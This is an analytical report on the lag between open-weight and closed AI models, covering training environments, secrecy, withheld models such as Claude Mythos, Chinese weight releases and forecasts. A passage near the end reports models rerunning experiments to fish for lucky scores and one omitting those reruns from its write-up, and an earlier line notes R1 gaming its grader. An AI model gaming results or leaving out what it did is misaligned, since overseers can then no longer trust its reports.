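Releasing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to collect feedback, because it doesn't automatically see what customers do when they run the model on their own machines or through another company. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. Moonshot and Zhipu can learn from users of their own services, but probably not from most of the traffic on Fireworks.

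There is little public evidence of how well online RL works at the largest scale, or of how much progress followers have made with it. In July, Brand noticed that DeepSeek was updating a preview of its V4 model every day, and suspected that the company had found a way to learn quickly from feedback. Lambert guessed that DeepSeek was just uploading new versions as an ordinary RL run progressed.

### Will private environments lengthen the lag?

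Open-weight models matched the first useful coding agents in about five to six months, even though closed developers were already buying private training environments. This suggests that the environments were not a lasting barrier. But the catch-up times come from public benchmarks, and open models do worse on private benchmarks, as one would expect if their training tasks covered a narrower range of work.

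Brand, who works at Prime Intellect, had an experience that fits this pattern when he tried Kimi K3 on his own programming. K3's code was simpler and easier to read than Codex's, but Codex then found unusual cases that K3 had missed. He put K3 at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out about three months before K3, so by this one user's judgement the practical lag was at most slightly longer than the lag on broad benchmarks.

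The vendors' business model helps followers. Lambert and Brand think Chinese developers could buy the same environments as American ones later, perhaps at a discount. The Information doubts that the vendors have any lasting advantage over one another, which gives them a reason to seek more buyers. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and wants Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Anthropic's purchases may also help its rivals. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors partly to turn environments into a cheap, standard product, and lower prices would benefit every buyer.

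Followers may also obtain private data without buying it. Huxiu reports that Mercor lost 4 terabytes of data in a breach, after which Meta suspended its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* predicts that followers, especially in China, will try to get the data, but this is not evidence that any of them have.

Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the US government could use existing law to stop American vendors from selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Those laboratories would then depend more on Chinese vendors, which Huxiu places six months to a year behind American ones. The laboratories could still extract tasks from public code and have models create more, as SWE-rebench and SWE-smith did.

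Private environments will therefore probably lengthen the lag by months at most for programming and routine office work. The tasks are cheap compared with compute, several companies sell them, and models can increasingly produce them. The effect could be larger where training depends on scarce human judgement or customer feedback.

### Work without a cheap scorer

Automatic scoring works well when the result is a fact, a number or a program that has to pass tests, but less well when many answers are acceptable and the differences between them matter.

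| Kind of work | What a program can check cheaply | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a bug | Whether the tests pass | Whether the code is well designed and easy to change |
| Preparing slides for a client | Whether the file opens and contains the required facts | Whether the argument is clear and persuasive |
| Giving legal or medical advice | Whether it covers a list of expected points | Whether it suits the person's situation |
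| Working with someone over several days | Whether each request gets a response | Whether the model understood what the person wanted |
| Doing original research | Whether the code runs and the calculations agree | Whether the question was worth asking and the conclusion is sound |

Some long tasks are easy to score. In one of Moonshot's tests, K3.1 Pro spent 167 rounds improving a simulated human body until it could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing at once. The number of seconds before a fall is easy to measure.

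OpenAI's GDPval shows how expensive the alternative can be. It contains more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or making a commercial from existing footage, and many would take a person several hours. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's and choose the better. This is practical for an occasional test, but RL needs far more judgements. Suppose a developer makes 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, and an expert who earns $100 an hour takes half an hour to judge each attempt. Judging one pass through the tasks would cost $3.2 million and take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

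Developers can reduce the cost by having experts write a rubric, a list of grading criteria, and letting a language model apply it. Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to automate the writing. Models can also learn to get higher scores from the grader without doing better work, as R1 did.

Developers can also skip RL and fine-tune on good examples. Barber and Denain explain that this is practical when good work is easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder told them that trailing laboratories tend to prefer it because large RL systems are hard to run. Transcripts from stronger closed models can supply some of the examples, but they are less useful for tasks those models do badly.

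Reproduction may be slowest in this kind of work because followers cannot generate the training signal automatically from public material. They have to pay experts, build good graders or attract enough customers to learn from. Leaders face the same difficulty, but they have larger budgets and more feedback from people who use their models at work. The resulting lag would be hard to detect because most benchmarks test work that a program or a model can score easily.

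## What laboratories publish and release

Followers need chips, data and practice tasks to match a frontier result. How soon anyone can download a matching model also depends on what companies choose to make public. The leading developer decides whether to publish its methods and whether to sell the model or keep it in-house. A follower that catches up then decides whether to release its own model's weights.

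### The end of the detailed training report

In 2020, OpenAI publicly described how it had built GPT-3. Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities cover nine models of that generation, and the developers of all nine published the model's architecture, training process and settings. They shared code, data and weights less often. In November 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more secretive. He expected them to do so to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets, reduce misuse of their work and attract less attention from regulators.

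Four months later, OpenAI left nearly all such details out of its report on GPT-4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released several of their largest recent systems without disclosing training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of the 95 notable models from 2025 that the index covers, developers released 80 without training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. Cottier's forecast was right, but one correct forecast at 70% confidence is little evidence of how well he forecasts in general.

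The total number of AI publications is a poor guide to what outsiders can learn about the leading systems. That total is still growing, but companies working alone produced 87 of those 95 models, and universities working alone produced one.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. The fall is hard to interpret because the criteria changed in 2025 and companies were added, including xAI, which scored 14. The rise in 2024 was also partly artificial, because companies could earn points that year by submitting information they had never published before.

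Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are more informative. The developer AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but withheld the figure in 2025. Training data and training compute are now among the things companies disclose least about, and anyone trying to reproduce a result would want to know about both.

### What secrecy about methods costs a follower

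Cottier estimates that publishing all the settings of a GPT-3-like model saves a follower 8% of the compute it needs, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. In the lag formula, with compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, losing an 8% saving adds

ln(1/0.92) / (ln 4 + ln 3) ≈ 0.034 years,

or about 12 days. Losing 20% would add about a month. Reinforcement learning has more parts that can go wrong, so its settings may be worth more, though the groups that rebuilt R1's method got good results with quite different ones.

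Knowing what to try is worth much more. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, it would have taken another six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months, for anyone else to discover either. Even just delaying publication helps the leader. He estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, and he believes both delays slowed other developers significantly.

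A company that sells its model can't keep its methods secret for long. Within months of o1's release, DeepSeek and Moonshot had published their own reasoning methods. Other groups publish methods, datasets, software and smaller models, and each of these makes the closed model easier to rebuild. Cottier calls this kind of process a diffusion cascade. In the GPT-3 era, for example, Meta and EleutherAI built on training code that Nvidia had published.

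These companies do less well on the transparency index, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta average 30 points, well below the overall mean. The two findings are compatible, because many of the index's points are for things like usage statistics and whistleblower policies, which don't help anyone train a model. Moonshot may be growing more guarded, though. It launched K3.1 Pro without any figures for data or compute.

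Knowledge also spreads without papers, as Anthropic's rumoured two-week rebuild of o1's method suggests. Researchers carry it when they move between companies and countries. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate in Pittsburgh (Associated Press, 2026), though a degree from years ago is evidence of good training, not of leaked secrets. Knowledge may now spread less this way. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, most steeply in the last year. Fewer arrivals should eventually mean fewer people taking American know-how home, but it is unclear how much they ever took.

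### Claude Mythos and the private head start

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public learned of the model six weeks later from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The programmer Simon Willison, who supported the restriction, explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

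| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since staff first used Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives it to selected partners | 42 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public | 105 |
| 29 September | Anthropic reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can also build complete cyberattacks | 217 |

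In June, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. Soon afterward, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The company suspended both for everyone, according to the ITPro headline *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Public access later resumed.

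The lag depends heavily on the starting date. Amazon's Ergo came out 175 days after the public release of Fable 5, whose level it matched on Raschka's index. The gap is 280 days, or about nine months, if counted from the day Anthropic's staff first used Mythos. That is an upper limit, because the February version was probably weaker than Fable 5.

Earlier models also had private head starts. GPT-4's lasted about twice as long as the 105 days here, and OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared misuse. The Decoder notes that alternatives were already available by the time OpenAI released it that November.

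### How much a follower loses when a model stays private

Withholding a model also keeps followers from distilling it, which means training their own models on its outputs. Anthropic had this protection while only Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview, but its later arrangement protects much less. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, and they score 74.6% and 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. A distiller with access to Fable therefore has a teacher nearly as good as Mythos at everything the safeguards don't restrict. Anthropic has tried to prevent this too. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for misuse, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* lists distillation among their targets.

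Open-weight models take six to seven months to catch up in cybersecurity, compared with about three in general ability. A longer delay in cybersecurity would be expected if these restrictions work, but it doesn't prove that they do, because cyberattacks are long tasks, and open-weight models lag on long tasks anyway.

The leader can learn from its own private models. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which seemed stronger than Mythos 5. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Data from such a model can help train its successor, while followers have to use data from weaker models. However, Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been, and Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains experimental versions it doesn't intend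 to release.

On 30 November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

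The two delays have opposite effects on the lag. Later pretraining slows the frontier, which gives followers up to six more weeks to catch up. The pause on releases lets Anthropic's private lead grow, and nobody outside the company can measure it. If Anthropic finishes a better model next spring but doesn't release it, and an open-weight model then matches Fable 5.2, the open-weight model will appear level with Anthropic on a public index even though it is a full model behind.

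Other companies can still release models that advance the public frontier. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, but Astra was on sale by the autumn. Even so, companies are likely to withhold more models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who think that AI's power is growing faster than people's ability to control it.

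Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Even the low end of that range is twice the current lag on Raschka's index. Unreleased models could account for some of the difference, but Amodei doesn't explain how he measures the lead, and he offers the range as an upper limit.

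### Why Chinese companies give their weights away

A shortage of chips partly explains why some companies let competitors download models that cost a great deal to train. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses less by letting others serve them. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it presented Kimi K3, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that releasing the weights lets other organisations host the model. DW also links the Chinese preference for open models to American restrictions on chips.

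Publicity also matters, especially to companies that depend on investors' money. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had revenue of $106 million in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of that year. Yet at times in 2026 its market value exceeded $127 billion, about 1,200 times its revenue. When Moonshot launched K3, Zhipu's shares fell by 40% in two days. With a valuation that high, Zhipu needs people to keep talking about its models, and releasing free weights is a quick way to get developers to try them. Investors may eventually ask why other companies earn money from hosting those models.

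DeepSeek and Alibaba are under less pressure to earn money directly from their models. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for DeepSeek's early work. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit when customers run a free model on its machines.

Moonshot's licences have become more restrictive. In July 2025, it released Kimi K2 under a standard permissive licence with one added condition, that very large products display the model's name. K3's licence goes further, as Willison (2026) noted when the weights came out. It requires any company that sells access to language models and has, with its affiliates, earned more than $20 million in any 12 months to sign a separate agreement (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*). Organisations that use K3 only internally are exempt.

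These terms give Moonshot a say in the big hosting companies' business, and probably a share of it. They hardly affect the lag, because anyone can still download K3 on the day of release, study it and train it further. The licence doesn't forbid training another model on K3's outputs, and an attacker would ignore the terms anyway.

Alibaba has gone further and withheld the weights of some of its best models entirely. In 2025 it released many smaller Qwen models but offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service. In July 2026 it previewed a new Qwen model that it ranks second only to Fable, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. If Alibaba withholds that model's weights too, statistics on open-weight models will omit one of the strongest Chinese models.

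The Chinese government could also start restricting the release of weights. According to the headline of a Financial Times article of 21 July 2026, listed by the Hoover Institution, it is consulting companies on how to stop the West acquiring China's advanced technologies and star start-ups. This seems aimed more at takeovers than downloads, but published weights are also advanced technology. Releases have continued so far. Moonshot published K3's weights six days after the article and K3.1 Pro's in November.

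American companies have not been a dependable alternative. Meta restricted access to its early models before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 to everyone. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score on the transparency index has since fallen from 60 to 31. By December 2026, the best American open-weight model came from Amazon, which was about six months behind.

### If some of these companies stopped

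When fewer companies release weights, the lag grows for longer between releases. Suppose each company publishes a new model every six months, the companies' releases are evenly spaced, and every model is three months behind when it comes out. The average lag is then three months plus half the time between successive releases.

| Companies releasing weights | Time between releases | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
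| 4 | 1.5 months | 3.75 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |

Losing two of the four companies adds less than a month in this example, and losing three adds just over two months. In reality, the companies are not equally good. If the leading ones stop, the remaining models will also be further behind when they come out, so the effect would be larger than the table suggests.

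China has other companies that can replace Moonshot and Alibaba as sources of open-weight models. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all open-weight and came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Popularity partly reflects price, so the list doesn't rank the models by ability, but it shows that several companies release models that people want. Another candidate is the internet company Meituan, whose LongCat-2.0 performed about as well as models that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February, according to Fortune.

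However, some of these companies rely on each other. If Moonshot closed its next model, the others would lose a teacher model whose full reasoning they can read and a source of published methods. They would still have the old weights, which nobody can withdraw, but those would quickly become outdated.

The companies might also all stop giving away their models at the same time. Beijing could order them to, or customers could become willing to pay frontier prices for the models, which would give the companies less reason to release them for free. If all of them had already stopped, the lag would now be six months, which is Amazon's.

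### The decision that matters most

Of these decisions, the release of weights has most affected when the public gets a matching model. DeepMind had Gopher well over a year before outside researchers could get a comparable model, OPT-175B. The 130-day figure for o1 exists only because DeepSeek, unlike Moonshot, published its weights.

Judging by Cottier's estimate, secrecy about training settings seems to delay followers by weeks, though it matters far more to anyone who wants to rebuild the recipe and not just match the score. Anthropic lengthened its private head start by up to 105 days by withholding Mythos, a closed model. The gap is longer because it is measured from an earlier date. Withholding the model delayed followers' results only to the extent that they would have benefited from training on its outputs, and there is no good estimate of that delay for GLM-5.3.

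This ranking depends on leaders continuing to sell models close to their best. If Anthropic's pause lasts and its rivals copy it, followers will lose the outputs of the strongest models and the news of what those models can do. By Cottier's estimate, news of what GPT-3 could do saved followers about six months, which is as long as the gap between Amazon and the closed frontier.

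## Forecasts of the lag and how they have fared

In mid-2026, several people made forecasts of the lag. The date for one forecast has passed, another covers a period that hasn't ended, and most of the rest come due in 2027.

### Zero lag by 3 December

On 22 June 2026, Doubleword charted the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points, extended forward, reached zero around 3 December. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

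The forecast may have missed by less on Doubleword's own index. Raschka used a different index from the same company. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 45 days behind the American frontier on Doubleword's index, while Raschka's gives 84 days when counted to the same date. A similar reduction would still leave K3.1 Pro well over a month behind.

Doubleword didn't take the line seriously either, and it repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks. The average lag was flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had risen moderately on most of the other benchmarks.

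The first problem was the choice of series. People shared that chart because it was dramatic, and among 18 series a few will usually slope steeply. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, so rapid catching up in coding looked like catching up in everything.

The forecast date was also very sensitive to the data. yaroslavvb, who used the same index, found a lag of nearly ten months in December 2024 and between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. A line from 10 months to 3.5 reaches zero in April 2027, while a line from 10 to 2 reaches it in early November 2026, so a six-week difference in the last value moves the forecast by five months. The early values are also unreliable, because the index uses today's hard tests, on which 2023 models all scored low and ranked in a partly random order.

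A chart with a point for every month also looks more informative than it is, because the same two models can determine the lag for several months in a row. Two dozen points may contain only a handful of independent observations.

The worst problem with the trend line is that it keeps the same slope even as the lag nears zero, when followers have nothing left to copy. To cut the lag from 10 months to 3.5 in a year and a half, open-weight models had to cover 24.5 months of the leaders' progress in 18 months. Followers can do that while they have somebody to copy, but extending the line puts open-weight models in the lead by January 2027.

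Assuming the lag would stay at its June level would have been more accurate than forecasting zero. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, or about 103 days, when it came out that month, by yaroslavvb's count. Raschka puts the lag at 93 days on 3 December and 64 days at K3.1 Pro's release. The no-change forecast misses those figures by 10 and 39 days, while a forecast of zero misses them by the full 93 and 64.

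Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can handle, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the lag would disappear in about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla doesn't make that forecast, and it notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

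### An open model of the Mythos class

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, estimated that open models of the Mythos class were four to eight months away, which means between October 2026 and February 2027. Whether he was right depends on which of Mythos's abilities an open model has to match.

The forecast looks accurate for general ability. Claude Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos Preview, since scaling01 gives them almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 160 and 161. K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's level on Raschka's index on 4 November, about five months after Mollick's estimate, and Amazon's Ergo matched that level on 1 December. Mollick may have been too cautious, because K3 had already beaten Fable 5 in July on the composite score that SemiAnalysis uses.

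The result is still undecided in cybersecurity, the reason Anthropic restricted Mythos. CAISI judged June's best open-weight model to be significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a working attack. An open-weight model therefore has to improve more to catch up in cybersecurity than in general ability.

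GLM-5.3 has come closest so far to matching Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that both models could build complete attacks, but Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag is too coarse to show whether GLM-5.3 has matched Mythos Preview's jump in capability or only the frontier just before it. Mollick's forecast remains open until February.

News of attacks won't show whether forecasts of the lag were right. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge in critical vulnerability disclosures nicknamed "Black October". Such a surge looks much the same whether open or closed models found the flaws.

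### Forecasts that are still open

The most precise open forecast is scaling01's, from July. It extends straight lines fitted to the ECI scores of Chinese models to predict when those models will reach 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview.

| Trend line | Reaches 161 | 90% range | Time after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese model | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11 months |
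| Moonshot's models | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 months |
| Zhipu's models | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 months |

These lines can't all be right, because they show the best Chinese model, which must be at least as good as Moonshot's, reaching 161 ten weeks later than Moonshot's does. The ranges also understate the uncertainty, because they treat 161 as exact. Epoch AI has no score for Mythos Preview, and converting from Anthropic's own index gives anything from 158 to 166. Moonshot's line rises 13.8 points a year, or one point about every 26 days, so a true score of 158 would make Moonshot's date more than two months earlier, and 166 would make it more than four months later.

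K3.1 Pro may already have passed 161 on the ECI. It equals Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 166 on the ECI according to Mantell and Stewart. If the two models are also level on the ECI, Moonshot passed 161 on 4 November, three days before the start of its forecast range. But a match on one index is weak evidence of a match on the other, because K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI.

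Over the longer run, the forecast depends on the choice of index. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's curves show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, with Moonshot passing Anthropic in February. On the ECI, the curves show Chinese models never catching up, because Anthropic's line is the steepest.

Nathan Lambert based his mid-2026 bets in Interconnects on economics rather than on trend lines fitted to past data. He expects open-weight developers to keep pace on established benchmarks while closed laboratories clearly draw ahead in practical work, where they learn from their customers. The benchmark prediction has held so far. The prediction about practical work may never be settled, because it has no number or date and benchmarks measure such work poorly.

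His bet on funding is easier to check. He expects Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. If money became tight in December, the effect should start to show between March and September 2027. This assumes that investors want revenue and that the laboratories can't earn enough from models anyone may download. Demand for K3 doesn't show that they can, because a popular company may still lose money on every user.

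Cloutier and colleagues claim that catch-up time halves with each era of models. They put it at 4.8 months for the last era, which would make it about 2.4 months for the next. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks a new training run alone takes a follower perhaps three months. By that estimate, followers could catch up in 2.4 months only if the next advance comes from post-training, or if they are already working on it when the leader shows its result.

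The halving of the lag is also partly due to how often the leaders release models. Closed laboratories released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Catching up took about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 closed releases, respectively. On this view, followers have stayed two or three models behind, and the lag shrank because releases became more frequent. Another halving would probably require the leaders to release models even faster. Nobody can score the forecast until people broadly agree on when the next era began.

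### If AI does the research

All these forecasts extend trends from a period when people did most of the research. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes how that is changing. AI agents now write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Better models can do more research, which produces better models, but AISI stresses that nobody knows how fast this loop will run and that it could slow down.

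The laboratories' own figures are striking but hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports that the amount of text each OpenAI researcher generates with AI more than doubled with Sol, but this measures how much researchers use the model and may not reflect how much they discover. Anthropic stated in June that people made a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction in the incremental work between major shifts. It added that no AI system yet designs its successor without human help.

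METR's assessment of Anthropic is more useful because it comes from outside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing research.

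This could lengthen the lag even if the gap in compute stayed the same. The leaders get the best models first, including some they never release, and have enough chips to run many copies. Ho raised the possibility in April, when he thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but too small to change the competition.

The lag depends heavily on whether followers speed up too. Suppose, for illustration, that open-weight models start three months behind and the leaders then work at twice their old pace for a year.

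| Followers' pace | Backward-looking lag after a year | Forward-looking lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 times the old pace | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| Twice the old pace | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |

In the first row, the leaders make 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, and the followers make 12, so the gap between them grows from 3 months to 15. The leaders covered that gap in the last 7.5 months, but the followers will need 15, so the usual backward-looking measurements would understate the wait by half. In the last row, the gap stays the same and both groups cross it in half the time.

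The record since October 2025 looks more like the lower rows. If Anthropic's doubling had applied to the whole frontier and followers had kept their old pace, a three-month lag would have grown to about eight months by November 2026. But K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out. Anthropic isn't the whole frontier and the indexes differ, but followers must have sped up considerably as well. Their own agents, distillation and more compute may have contributed.

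Some of the followers' models are good enough to help with AI research. On KernelBench, which tests the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, scaling01 puts K3 at the frontier with Fable 5. Faster code reduces the chip time each experiment needs, which matters most to a laboratory short of chips.

A follower would gain more from an agent that could rebuild a rival's method from a paper or a rumour. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of something close to this. The researchers picked a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper describing the technique, 3,000 chip-hours each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one, and the researchers compared its gain with that of the human-devised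 technique.

Sol achieved 15% of the human gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training and seems to have borrowed from older work. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its own out of its write-up. A lab that relied on these agents would have to check everything they reported.

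The follow-up tests are more relevant to followers because the models did not have to invent the technique themselves. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were trained later and showed signs of having memorised the paper. Astra partly rebuilt the technique and got the best score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments failed. Fable 5 was given the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original result.

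In October 2026, even a strong closed model given the recipe could not reliably reproduce one training method. The test covered a single technique on a limited budget, and Owen and Bye say models are improving exceptionally fast at this kind of work. The result is also compatible with METR's doubling. An agent that can't finish a research project alone can still save a skilled team a lot of time. Moonshot and DeepSeek have such teams, and groups without them gain less. For now, automated research probably speeds up the leaders and the best followers alike, while weaker developers fall further behind.

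### Signs to watch

The most direct test, already under way, is whether an open-weight model matches Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, on Raschka's index by late March 2027. A match by then would have taken about as long as R1 took to match o1-preview.

| What to watch | Sign of a longer lag | Sign of a shorter lag |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight match for Fable 5.2 | None by the end of March 2027 | One by the end of January |
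| Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 | No Chinese model there by mid-June 2027 | One there before the end of December 2026 |
| Private benchmarks | Open models more than ten months behind | Open models less than six months behind |
| The 32-step simulated network attack | Open-weight models still finish it only occasionally | One finishes in at least six of ten attempts, as the best closed models did |
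| Source of the leaders' gains | Much larger base models | More post-training of existing ones |
| Money | Moonshot or Zhipu delays models or closes them | Both keep raising money and releasing weights |
| Research agents | Only the leaders' private models can rebuild a new method | Open-weight models can do it from a published paper |

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to scaling01, Mythos is rumoured to have about 10 trillion, and OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX AI are working on models of that size. If the next advances depend on base models that large, Moonshot could no longer keep up just by post-training K3 again.

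The first two rows are easy to misread if the leading developers hold models back and their private lead grows. Where developers publish the date staff first used a model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, that date helps correct for this.

Prime Intellect runs a public test that puts research agents in a position like a follower's. The agents, some of them open-weight models, get a script that trains a small language model to a set quality in 3,290 steps. They know that a better method exists but have to find it themselves. The latest human record claim is 2,600 steps. Comparing how much of that difference open-weight and closed agents can close would show whether followers are getting the same help from AI as leaders. Epoch AI also plans to repeat its own test with more techniques.

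Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the leaders pull ahead in those abilities first, the public indexes could be slow to show it.

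## What the evidence implies for governing the spread of capabilities

Open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones on a broad index and, by Barry's estimate, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A government that fears a particular capability can try to lengthen that delay with chip controls, or use the delay to prepare, for example by speeding up security updates. Some policies, such as a ban on Chinese models, do little to achieve either.

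### Preparing for the spread or preventing it

Toner, who in 2025 called this delay the adaptation buffer, distinguishes two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning whichever models are most advanced at the time. The other is a fixed capability, meaning one dangerous ability in any model that has it. Governments can track the few companies at the frontier, but as a fixed ability gets cheaper, they have more and more people to watch.

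She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay when a capability becomes widely available, and she supports limited efforts to do that. The other is to recognise earlier that the capability is coming, which can take far fewer resources. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it and gave it to partners. Telling the main software makers on the first day could have given them up to six more weeks to prepare, whatever Chinese developers did.

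*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail what preparing involves. It also starts from falling costs, and notes that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. It traces harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the attempt succeeds, and wider damage follows. Most policy on advanced AI addresses the first two steps. Adaptation takes those as given and addresses the other three, much as people adjust to a warmer climate as well as cutting emissions.

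One of their examples is a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The last column below is a rough judgement and not part of their framework.

| Stage | Examples from Bernardi and colleagues | What six months would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the attack | International justice agreements, better detection of intrusions | Better detection at well-run companies, but few new agreements |
| Defending against it | Defensive tools that use AI, networks for sharing information | A good deal, since both build on existing software and contacts |
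| Remedying the damage | Plans for rapid repair, spare capacity, compensation | Plans, but little new equipment |

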